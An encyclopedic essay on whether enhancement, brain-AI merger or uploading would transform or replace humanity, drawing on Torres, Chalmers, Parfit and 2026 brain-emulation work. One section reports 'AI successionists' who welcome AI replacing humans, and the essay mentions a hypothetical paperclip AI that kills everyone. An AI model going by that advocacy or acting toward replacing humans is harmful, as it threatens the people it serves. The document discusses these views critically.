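# Transformation or replacement: when a radically changed humanity is still humanity

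## The difference between changing and being replaced

Human beings may one day alter themselves, or build other beings to follow them, until nobody alive resembles the people of today. Such a future could be described as a *transformation*, in which humanity continues to exist, however different it becomes, or as a *replacement*, in which humanity ceases to exist and other beings take its place. The resulting beings are usually called *posthumans*, meaning beings descended from or created by humans, with capacities so far beyond ours that they no longer count as human by present standards.

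It is hard to tell change from replacement. Suppose parents alter their children's genes slightly in every generation, and after forty generations (roughly a thousand years) nobody resembles present people in body or mind. Many people would call that growth. Now suppose instead that all the parents of a single generation have children of that final type. Or suppose that somebody painlessly kills every human and builds beings of the final type in their place, which most people would readily call extinction. All three cases end with the same beings, so anyone who considers only who exists at the end has to judge them alike. All three are fine if the newcomers are good enough, and all three are losses if what matters is the survival of *Homo sapiens*. To judge them differently, one has to find a difference in how the newcomers came about and explain why it matters.

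### Three routes and six cases

Most of the discussion concerns three kinds of technology.

An *enhancement* is an intervention that raises a human capacity above the normal range, and a *radical* enhancement raises it far beyond what any human now has. Genetic enhancement matters most here because small changes to an embryo's DNA can be inherited and add up over generations.

*Merger* means joining a human brain and an AI into one system, usually through a brain-computer interface, which picks up signals from neurons and may send signals back. The brain stays in place, and the machine part can grow around it.

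*Uploading* means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. A scan would record the brain's working structure in enough detail for software to simulate it, and the running simulation is called an emulated mind. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked, the computer's owner could copy, pause or edit the mind like any other software.

Six imagined cases pull apart the things that might matter in such changes.

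1. *Slow editing.* Each generation alters its children slightly, and after forty generations nobody resembles the people of today in body or mind. This is the baseline: slow, biological and peaceful, with an unbroken line of descent.
2. *Growing implant.* People add machine thinking to their brains. The brain does nearly all the thinking at first and a thousandth of it fifty years later. What changes is the substrate, the material in which the thinking happens, and the same people can live through the whole of it.
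3. *Copied minds.* Everyone uploads, people copy and edit the uploads, and the copies compete for work over many rounds. The factor here is competition, which can settle what minds are like in the end without anyone having chosen it.
4. *Artificial children.* People stop having biological children and raise artificial ones, and the last human dies of old age in their company. Biological descent stops, although upbringing goes on and nobody dies early.
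5. *One-generation switch.* All parents of one generation have children of the final type from slow editing. Nobody kills anyone. Compared with slow editing, only the speed differs.
6. *Killing and replacement.* Somebody kills all humans painlessly and builds beings of that same final type in their place. The new factor is killing.

Some of these comparisons isolate a single factor better than others. Slow editing and the one-generation switch make a good pair. The killing case differs from the one-generation switch in two respects, because it involves both killing and a break in the line of descent. The case of artificial children helps a little to separate the two, since descent stops without anyone being killed. But the control is imperfect, because those children are artificial and grow up among humans. In the case of copied minds, the substrate changes before competition starts, so to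 see the effect of competition, one has to compare the world just after everyone has uploaded with the world many rounds later.

### Being the same and being similar

Part of the confusion comes from the two meanings of the word "same". A woman of eighty is the same person as the baby in an old photograph, though the two look nothing alike. Two new coins from one mint look exactly alike but are separate coins. Philosophers call the first relation numerical identity and the second qualitative identity.

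We can't tell from resemblance alone whether humanity has continued. The people at the end of slow editing would be utterly unlike us, but they may still be humanity at a later stage, as an old woman is a later stage of the baby she once was. If somebody killed everyone alive today and built perfect copies of them, many would still say that we had died and something else had arrived.

Biologists face a version of this problem with species. In *anagenesis*, a whole population changes along one line of descent until biologists give the later form a new name. In *cladogenesis*, a population splits in two and the branches evolve separately; the parent form may persist alongside the new one or die out. When a species disappears by anagenesis, biologists call it *phyletic extinction*, or pseudoextinction, because the lineage continues. The dodo went extinct in the ordinary sense, since the last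 dodo died and left no descendants of any species. A species that undergoes phyletic extinction need not have a last member. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents by any ordinary test, and taxonomists draw the boundary where it is convenient.

Slow editing fits this description well. The one-generation switch also follows a single line of descent, but its boundary would be clear, and people could identify the last *Homo sapiens* and record when that person died. If some parents declined to take part, the switch would be cladogenesis, with two populations living side by side. The artificial children and the beings in the killing case have no biological ancestors, so neither term applies. The terms also don't help much with implants, since a person with an implant is the same organism as before.

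The "pseudo" in pseudoextinction means only that the lineage continues, which it can do even if the descendants lose everything that anyone valued about their ancestors.

### Torres's kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies the ethics of human extinction, has proposed finer distinctions. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counted at least six types of extinction that humanity could undergo and defined three of them:

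- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, whether or not it leaves successors.
- *Final extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out for good and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, even the familiar hypothetical AI that kills everyone because it needs their atoms to make paperclips. In that case, humanity has undergone terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is itself a successor. It is also a normative extinction if one thinks that a world of paperclips contains nothing of value. Torres's other example of normative extinction is a population of machines that behave intelligently but have no conscious experience. For those who believe that nothing has value without consciousness, having such successors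 is no better than having no successors.

Whether a normative extinction has occurred depends on what the person judging thinks successors ought to be like, so two people who agree on every fact about the machines could still disagree.

Torres discusses scenarios close to three of the six cases: engineered posthumans who arise within a generation or two, machines that remain after humans dwindle away, and a successor that kills us. The table extends the definitions to all six.

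| Case | Terminal? | Final? | Normative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow editing | Yes, by phyletic extinction | No | Depends on the final type |
| 2. Growing implant | No, while living humans carry the implants | No | Possibly, as the brain's share shrinks |
| 3. Copied minds | Yes, once no biological humans remain | No | Depends on what competition removes |
| 4. Artificial children | Yes, when the last human dies | No | Yes if, say, the children are not conscious |
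| 5. One-generation switch | Yes, when the last parents die | No | Depends on the final type |
| 6. Killing and replacement | Yes, at once | No | Depends on the final type |

The first entry is open to dispute. "Dies out" suggests that a line of descent ends, which doesn't happen in slow editing. But Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, treats re-engineering our species into a posthuman one as a way of going extinct. In Torres's usage, it is enough for extinction that no *Homo sapiens* remain.

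None of the six cases is a final extinction. Slow editing, the one-generation switch and the killing case get the same answer for each of the three types of extinction, because the types classify outcomes and these cases have the same outcome. If the resulting beings lack something essential, all three cases are normative extinctions, including slow editing.

To separate them, we need another of Torres's distinctions, between Going Extinct, which is the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) compares this to the difference between dying and being dead. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humans died out, draws a related distinction between "killing-extinction" and "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. This makes the killing case easy to identify, but even that case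 leaves some room for argument, because Epicureans hold that a painless, unexpected death does not harm the person who dies.

Focusing on the process doesn't explain why anyone would object to the one-generation switch, though, since nobody in it needs to suffer or die early. Someone who accepts slow editing but rejects the switch can't be objecting to the final state, which is the same in both. They must think that speed matters in itself, or that it causes some harm that the description leaves out.

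The word "human" adds a further complication. Finneron-Burns found in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use "humanity" both for all living humans and for human abilities and achievements. Some definitions are broader still, such as Nick Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", which Torres cites. Under that definition, even the killing case need not count as human extinction, provided the new beings are intelligent. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one of them works to replace the species the other wants to save.

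### Who holds which view

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). At another gathering of the same name, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, Faggella defined the successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

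The people in New York wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to carry some version of humanity forward through longer lives, sharper minds and eventually uploading. One biologist wanted to let an AI work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company thought it acceptable if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. People who welcome AI as humanity's rightful heir in this way are now called *AI successionists*.

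Samuel calls successionism "not a fringe view" and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event. That is decent evidence that some people who build AI listen to successionists, but weak evidence of how common the view is, since Faggella chose the guests. Faggella himself told Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who had come to argue that AI should remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

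Still, the idea is older than the symposium, and some of its supporters are prominent. Torres collected their statements in a 2024 Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1989 that he cheerfully concluded the human race was in its last century. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, calls succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017 and argued that we should engineer our own extinction if artificial creatures would have better lives.

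Torres openly opposes all these people. The record is more mixed on effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has agreed that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human. The investor Garry Tan, who uses the movement's label, says it does not stand for replacing humans with robots. Torres suspects that Tan's claim is marketing, but the movement could equally be a loose group whose members disagree.

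In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that such ideas catch on around AI companies because people who build a technology they fear is dangerous feel a strain, and welcome a story in which their work makes them heroes and the future turns out well. This may be the correct psychological explanation, but it leaves open whether the successionists are right about the ethics.

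Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of merger, and says he created Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has shown more interest in uploading. Torres recounts that in 2018 Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with the company Nectome to have their brains preserved. Musk counts himself among the "humanists" who oppose the "extinctionists". Torres puts him with the extinctionists, arguing that merging brains with AI leads to a world in which posthumans push biological humans aside. So Musk and Torres disagree about whether something like the growing implant would transform humanity or replace it.

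Among those who want to keep humanity as it is, Pope Leo has written in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of a duty to "remain profoundly human". Samuel shares his dislike of successionism but finds this insufficient because humans have always changed. A farming diet, for example, reshaped our jaws long before gene editing. Samuel wants a humanism that people can use to decide which changes to accept. Torres accepts that our species will disappear in the very long run, but opposes any posthuman "replacing or marginalizing" it "within the next few centuries or millennia". Slow editing falls within that period because it takes about a thousand years. Torres's objection to it therefore depends on whether descendants who arrive that gradually count as replacing anyone.

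## Whether a person survives gradual brain replacement or uploading

In slow editing, nobody alive at the start is still alive at the end, so no individual has to ask whether they will survive it. Merger and uploading do raise that question, because their advocates mostly recommend them as ways for each of us to go on living. If the advocates are right, a world of uploaded minds would contain the same people who lived in the old one. If they are wrong, the case of copied minds begins much like the killing case, because everybody dies, though perhaps willingly, and duplicates inherit their belongings.

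### Moravec's operation and the forms of uploading

The best-known picture of gradual replacement comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) puts you awake in an operating room with a robot surgeon and an idle computer. The surgeon opens your skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. It scans the clump without damaging it, writes a program that models what the clump does, and runs the program on a small part of the computer, where fine wires supply the same inputs that the neurons get. Then it places tiny relays around the clump and gives you a button. While you hold the button down, the program replaces the clump; when you let go, the neurons take over again. If you notice no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons,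 so this would happen about 860 million times. By the end your mind runs on the computer, and you never lost your train of thought. Finally, the surgeon disconnects your old body and installs the computer in a new one.

The philosopher David Chalmers has set out arguments both for and against surviving this sort of thing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms of uploading:

- *Destructive uploading*: technicians freeze the brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a simulation.
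- *Gradual uploading*: replacements take over bit by bit, as in Moravec's operation. In Chalmers's version a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place.
- *Non-destructive uploading*: a scan supplies the data for the simulation, and the original brain stays as it was. This would need much finer imaging than anyone has.

Each form raises two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you.

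### Whether the upload would have experiences

Chalmers supposes that every artificial neuron duplicates the input and output of the neuron it replaces. This would be impossible if neurons do something that no computer can simulate. As the replacements accumulate, the person's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade, or remain.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly during gradual brain replacement, its loss would depend on one tiny component. Fading looks more plausible, but then a patient halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as vivid as ever, because speech and belief depend on the brain's functional organisation, which hasn't changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness stays throughout.

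Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can accept the odd consequence. On that view, Moravec's button is a useless test, since the program will output "no difference" whether or not any experience has been lost. Chalmers grants that it is logically possible for uploading to turn everyone into zombies, beings that behave like us but experience nothing. His argument shows how strange that would be but doesn't rule it out.

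Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a biological view of this kind. They hold that only a living body that actively maintains itself against decay can be a subject of experience. They compare this self-maintenance to a pool of water and sensations to waves on its surface. On their view, a machine may imitate the sensations but lacks the self-maintenance beneath them. They are writing about AI, but an emulated mind also lacks a metabolism, so their view seems to rule out conscious uploads as well. It might still allow the patient in Moravec's operation to stay conscious through most of the procedure, because the patient keeps a living body until the last step.

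Bekkers and Ciaunica start from a metaphysics in which experience is fundamental. They accept that they can't choose between this and its rivals on data alone, and prefer it for its coherence and simplicity. A reader who doesn't share that preference has little reason to accept their argument. Chalmers replies to biological views in general that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness any more than how silicon could, and that we know of no difference between them that would favour neurons. This weakens the most common reason for denying that uploads would be conscious, but doesn't establish that they would be.

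### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Suppose the upload is conscious. It could still be somebody else, just as a perfect twin of yours would be.

Chalmers bases his pessimistic argument on a case in which the original person stays alive. Suppose a laboratory uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him, so that BioDave and DigiDave now both exist. Most of us would say that BioDave is Dave and therefore keeps Dave's house and friends.

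1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

One reply is that DigiDave is Dave after all. But BioDave has at least as good a claim, and if both are Dave, then they are the same person, even though they are now thinking different thoughts. *Closest-continuer* theorists instead reject the inference from one kind of uploading to the other. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. A drawback of this view is that whether you survive depends on what happens to somebody else.

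In the optimistic argument, one per cent of Dave's brain is replaced each month for 100 months. Dave*ₙ* is the person after *n* months, and Dave₀ is the original.

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

If Dave stays the same person each time one per cent of his brain is replaced, then he is the same person at the end, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies that he stays the same person from month to month has to say that replacing some particular one per cent kills him. The surgeon could also take smaller steps, down to a single neuron, and we all lose neurons anyway. A critic might say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly fades away. Chalmers answers that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing us too. But this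 answer works only if the material makes no difference, since ordinary turnover replaces living matter with more living matter.

Chalmers then speeds the process up, from months to hours, minutes and seconds, and sees no point at which a faster process differs in principle. That suggests a further argument:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant destructive uploading.
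3. So he survives instant destructive uploading.

This conclusion contradicts the pessimistic one, so they cannot both be true. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind, and reasonably confident that a person would survive it.

Other philosophers are also split. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys your body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those who replied, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and 31% the view that you die. The split was 67% to 22% among those who think personal identity depends on psychology, and 12% to 70% among those who think it depends on biology.

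### Why the pace might matter

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that the speed of replacement doesn't affect whether the person survives. They imagine replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and then speeding up the process until the whole brain is replaced at once. Anyone who thinks the person survives the slow version but not the instant one must accept either a sharp cut-off speed or a range of speeds at which the person partly survives, and Wiley and Koene find neither believable.

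Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that we already accept something like this about ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have your old car, but if it throws out every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Weber explains the difference with *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later ones. On this account, a new part becomes an old part once it has worked in the object for a while, and the object persists as long as old parts do most of the causing.

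Weber's toy model has 100 parts, each of which takes three units of time to bed in. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97% of the parts at work are old at any moment. At five per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. These figures fit the formula 1 − *k*/*T*, where *k* is the time a part takes to bed in and *T* is the time the whole replacement takes. An instant replacement has no overlap, so the figure is zero.

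So there is a reason to treat the instant case differently, but it supports slow replacement less than one might expect. Nobody knows *k* for an artificial neuron. If it were a tenth of a second, an upload lasting ten minutes would score above 99.9%. Weber's argument favours replacement in small steps, which can be very quick. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases in which it is indeterminate whether the person survives.

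### Parfit and what matters in survival

Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about the question "will it be me?". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and a person at another. Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and you are far more connected to yourself last week than to yourself at six. Psychological *continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old man who remembers nothing of his boyhood can still be continuous with the boy if he was strongly connected to himself from each day to the next.

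Parfit was a reductionist about identity, holding that a person's persistence consists only in facts like these, together with physical ones, and that there is no further fact about whether the later person is really you. He meant his *Combined Spectrum* thought experiment to make this hard to deny. It describes a range of possible operations on Parfit. In the mildest, surgeons change nothing. In the next, they replace a few cells, so that he becomes very slightly more like Greta Garbo. Each later operation replaces more, until in the most extreme case they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo at thirty out of new matter. The person who wakes up is clearly Parfit at one end of the range and clearly not at the other. If the question of whether that person is Parfit always has a yes or no answer, then somewhere along the range a few extra cells determine whether he survives, and nobody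 could ever discover where. Parfit concluded that the question is empty in the middle cases, because once we know how much of his body and mind remains, there is nothing more to know.

This is a problem for Chalmers's optimistic argument. If one more tiny replacement can never kill you, then Parfit would survive becoming Garbo in the Combined Spectrum. So something other than the small steps must make Dave's survival believable, most likely that his memories and character are still there at the end. They might not survive in the case of the growing implant. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul of their mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the last. Parfit gave more weight to connectedness, and little of it might remain after enough such stages.

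His case of division goes further. Surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so if just one transplant had succeeded we would say that he had survived. It can hardly be worse for him that both did. Yet the two are not the same person as each other, and neither has a better claim to be Parfit. So he has lost nothing worth having, although nobody afterwards is identical to him. Parfit's conclusion is that identity is not what matters in survival; what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. (Whether one can say the same about humanity is a separate question.)

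Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer to the pessimistic argument is to admit that DigiDave, the upload, isn't strictly Dave, but add that Dave has what matters in survival in both DigiDave and the biological person who remains. It is still hard to say which of them should own Dave's house.

Moravec defended a simpler view, that a person is a pattern, like a message that is still one message however many books print it. On this view, two fresh copies are one person, so nothing is lost if one is destroyed immediately. After a year apart they have become different people, and killing either is murder. Sienicki (2025), in *Algorithmic Idealism II*, draws on Parfit and likewise treats all instances of the same mental state as one identity. Parfit, however, did not believe that two people living side by side could both be the original.

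If technicians told BioDave, a minute after scanning him, that his copy was running well and that they would now dispose of him, he would be terrified. Moravec would call this terror a leftover from an evolutionary past in which each person had only one body. Others take it as good evidence that BioDave is about to lose everything.

### Objections from Olson, Schneider and Goldwater

Eric Olson defends *animalism*, the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives. His best-known argument starts from the premise that an animal with your brain is sitting in your chair and seems to be thinking. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you couldn't tell which one was you. On this view, uploading never transfers a person, because an animal can't be transmitted as data.

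As Weber points out, though, animalism is more compatible with gradual replacement. On the standard version of animalism, the brain is not essential to the organism, so Moravec's patient could survive the loss of every neuron as long as the body stayed alive. The patient would die only when the surgeon disconnected the body.

Many people find animalism hardest to accept when they imagine surgeons destroying all of a person's body except the brain, which keeps working. The person's thoughts continue, so the person seems to survive too. Some animalists respond that the organism survives as long as its brain does. A follower of Parfit can also concede that Olson is right about identity but deny that identity matters much, since someone may care more about their memories and projects continuing than about what happens to an animal.

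Susan Schneider objects to the view that a person is a pattern, because a pattern can have many instances at once and a person can't. She also argues that an ordinary concrete thing follows an unbroken path through space and time, whereas an uploaded mind would stop in one place and start in another, possibly years later. With Joseph Corabi, she has argued that gradual uploading has the same problems. According to Weber, Wiley and Koene reply that even a replacement neuron sits a few microns from the old one, so every kind of uploading involves some displacement, and any limit on the distance a person could survive would be arbitrary. But their reply works only if the cause of the later mind doesn't matter, which Weber disputes.

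Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that minds can be uploaded only if they are abstract objects, like the text of a book, which can have any number of copies. The leading theories of personal identity all treat a mind as a particular thing, which makes uploading impossible, and Goldwater calls Chalmers's argument unsound for that reason. Moravec would presumably have accepted the comparison with books. A defender of Chalmers could say that some particular things, such as amoebas, divide without being abstract. Goldwater also does not count gradual replacement as uploading, which Weber regards as a dispute about a word. In gradual replacement, one piece of hardware has its parts changed, and nothing needs to be transmitted.

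### How far brain emulation had come by 2026

All these arguments assume a perfect copy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a brain's outputs, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the causes inside the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

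No model they rated scored highly on all ten of their measures. The table gives their account of the five organisms they surveyed.

| Organism | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
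| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in patients | Human-scale test runs without real wiring |

A wiring map records which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strong each signal is, how learning alters it, or what hormones and other chemicals do. Modellers fill these gaps with assumptions. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes the assumptions behind the main model of the fly brain, which covers about 140,000 neurons. Every neuron in the model has the same firing threshold, and the number of contacts between two cells sets the strength of their connection. When the modellers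 switch on the sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held up while others didn't.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The video showed the fly walking, grooming and eating. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads a few of the brain's more than 1,000 output neurons and turns them into commands such as "go forward". Controllers already trained to imitate a fly then move the legs. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The critique *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* seems right that a short script telling the fly to groom when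 it meets dust and feed when it meets sugar would have produced much the same video, so the video can't show that the brain model is doing anything important.

The maps keep improving. On 3 September 2026, researchers from Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacks. According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, the map covers over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. It still shows only structure, so it doesn't supply the missing physiology.

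Mapping a whole human brain is far out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing a neuron in recent zebrafish work cost roughly $100. At that price, a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The process also destroys the brain, because technicians have to chemically fix and slice it before they can image it. If this research ever leads to uploading a person, it will most likely be the destructive kind that Chalmers would hesitate to undergo.

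Measuring a living brain in similar detail may be harder still. The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review, led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, that calls measurement a bigger obstacle than computing power. The review proposes modeling individual people by combining each person's MRI scans with detailed maps of small samples and statistics about typical circuits. Such a model might be useful to doctors, but if a person's memories depend on their particular synapses, a model with mostly typical ones would have few of those memories, and even Parfit would have little reason to count it as survival.

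## What humanity is and what it takes for it to persist

Humanity might end even if, as optimists believe, everyone who uploads survives, because humanity's survival is different from the survival of its individual members. Nearly everybody alive today will be dead in a century, but nobody calls that the end of humanity, because other people will have taken their place. Philosophers disagree about whether humanity would still exist if everyone had uploaded. Finneron-Burns thinks it would not. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who both write about threats to humanity's long-term future, think it could continue in uploaded beings.

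Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep replacing the ones that die. Philosophers distinguish a forest's *synchronic* identity conditions, which determine which trees belong to it now, from its *diachronic* identity conditions, which determine whether it is the same forest that stood there a thousand years ago. For humanity, the synchronic conditions determine who counts as a member at a given time, and the diachronic conditions determine how a later population must be related to us to still be humanity.

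The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, starts from individuals instead. Sauchelli assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, and treats "us" as simply the sum of you, me and everyone else. We then need to know what each of us is. If you are essentially an animal, no machine can be one of us. If you are a mind that could run on any suitable hardware, an AI might be one of us even though it never had a human body. (Sauchelli doubts that it would be, because digital systems may be incapable of the right kind of consciousness.)

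But a successor also has to be connected to us in some way. Otherwise, humanity could survive our extinction just because similar minds existed on a distant planet.

### Living humans and their line of descent

The simplest account, which is also the dictionary's, is that humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns tests it with three cases:

- *Last Man Standing*: a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just about feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
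- *The Stupid Virus*: a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on living without complex language, art or science.
- *Hell on Earth*: everyone leads a wretched life, for example because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

*Homo sapiens* survives in all three. Finneron-Burns expects most of us to feel that humanity has still ended, and concludes that humanity must consist of more than human bodies.

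The cases are better evidence about what we value than about what humanity is. A house gutted by fire may be worthless and still be the same house. Finneron-Burns recognizes that in Hell on Earth humanity might have ended or might merely have lost its value, and the other two cases are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that the couple's descendants unexpectedly repopulate the planet, or that the virus dies out after five generations and people start reasoning again. If humanity had ended, it would have come back from extinction, or a second humanity would have begun. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived a terrible period. And people living under a world tyranny could fairly object if told that humanity no longer exists.

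Slow genetic editing is a harder test for the simple account, because it then implies that humanity ends wherever taxonomists find it convenient to draw the species boundary.

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued instead that a species is a historical individual, a single thing spread out over space and time, and that organisms are parts of it much as cells are parts of a body. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed, but birds exactly like dodos that evolved on another planet would not be dodos, because they would have no place in the dodo's family tree. On this view, no particular trait is essential to a species, and its later members can look nothing like its earlier ones.

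If humanity is a line of descent of this sort, the people at the end of slow editing belong to it, but the beings built after the killing do not, even though they are physically identical to those people.

It is hard to say where a line of descent starts and stops. Ours runs back through *Homo erectus* and eventually to fish, but nobody thinks those fish were an early stage of humanity. Biologists can avoid this problem by counting a species as starting where its line splits off from its relatives. On that rule, though, our line would still be humanity until it split again or died out, even if our descendants had no more mental life than a barnacle.

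The one-generation switch raises another difficulty. Ordinary children get almost all of their genome from their parents. In the switch, designers make forty generations' worth of changes to a single embryo, and if these changes are extensive enough, the parents may contribute little except gestation and a surname. A defender of the descent account could say that this is still reproduction, or that descent comes in degrees and the switch involves less of it.

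Sauchelli considers using both descent and culture to decide whether humanity has persisted. Suppose environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, enjoy our art and improve on our technology. Many people would say that we had survived. Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, that belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other organism properly related to it, but not to barnacles or a hostile AI. The proper relation can include continuing our culture as well as sharing our ancestry.

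But H applies only to biological organisms. Sauchelli imagines a deteriorating environment in which people can stay alive only by gradually replacing everything but their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. They might later change back. Anyone who holds that we are essentially organisms with H has to call this our extinction, even if every replacement succeeds. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. Transhumanists who expect to survive uploading face the same difficulty, because they can't also define humanity as the organisms that have H.

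### Capacities, achievements and intelligent life

Perhaps humanity is defined by the capacities humans have. Finneron-Burns cites Johann Frick, a philosopher who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake. His list of our special capacities includes complex language, rational thought, responsiveness to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to make art and do science. This view would explain the reaction to the Stupid Virus, which leaves everyone alive but removes nearly all of these capacities. Derek Parfit described people with a similar view, who think the worst thing about extinction would be losing future achievements in science, the arts and justice, and that the mere sum of happiness matters little.

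If humanity consists of capacities, though, it can exist without humans. Uploads in robot bodies could write symphonies and make discoveries, and so could a conscious AI not copied from a human brain, or the minds on the distant planet. Someone who wants to exclude the aliens has to add a condition about origins.

Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", requires an origin on Earth. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species corresponds to what we have reason to value, and says that changing ourselves into another species might be very desirable, depending on what we became. Ord mostly writes about humans, but says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

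The two definitions differ more than they seem to. Suppose a pandemic kills us all and, fifty million years later, octopuses evolve enough intelligence to do engineering. Humanity would still exist under Bostrom's wording, because the octopuses would be intelligent and from Earth, but not under Ord's, because we had nothing to do with them. Yet even Ord's wording seems to include the beings in the killing case, provided they are moral agents and humans built them.

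Bostrom defines humanity this broadly in order to define existential risks, which include extinction and anything that permanently destroys the potential for desirable future development. He can therefore count a world run by a paperclip-making AI as a catastrophe without deciding whether humanity has gone extinct in it. But his definition of humanity is too broad to help us tell whether we have been replaced.

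Finneron-Burns's own proposal is much narrower, defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity has ended in all three test cases. It would also end if uploads or AI replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. On this view, a future of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than human extinction.

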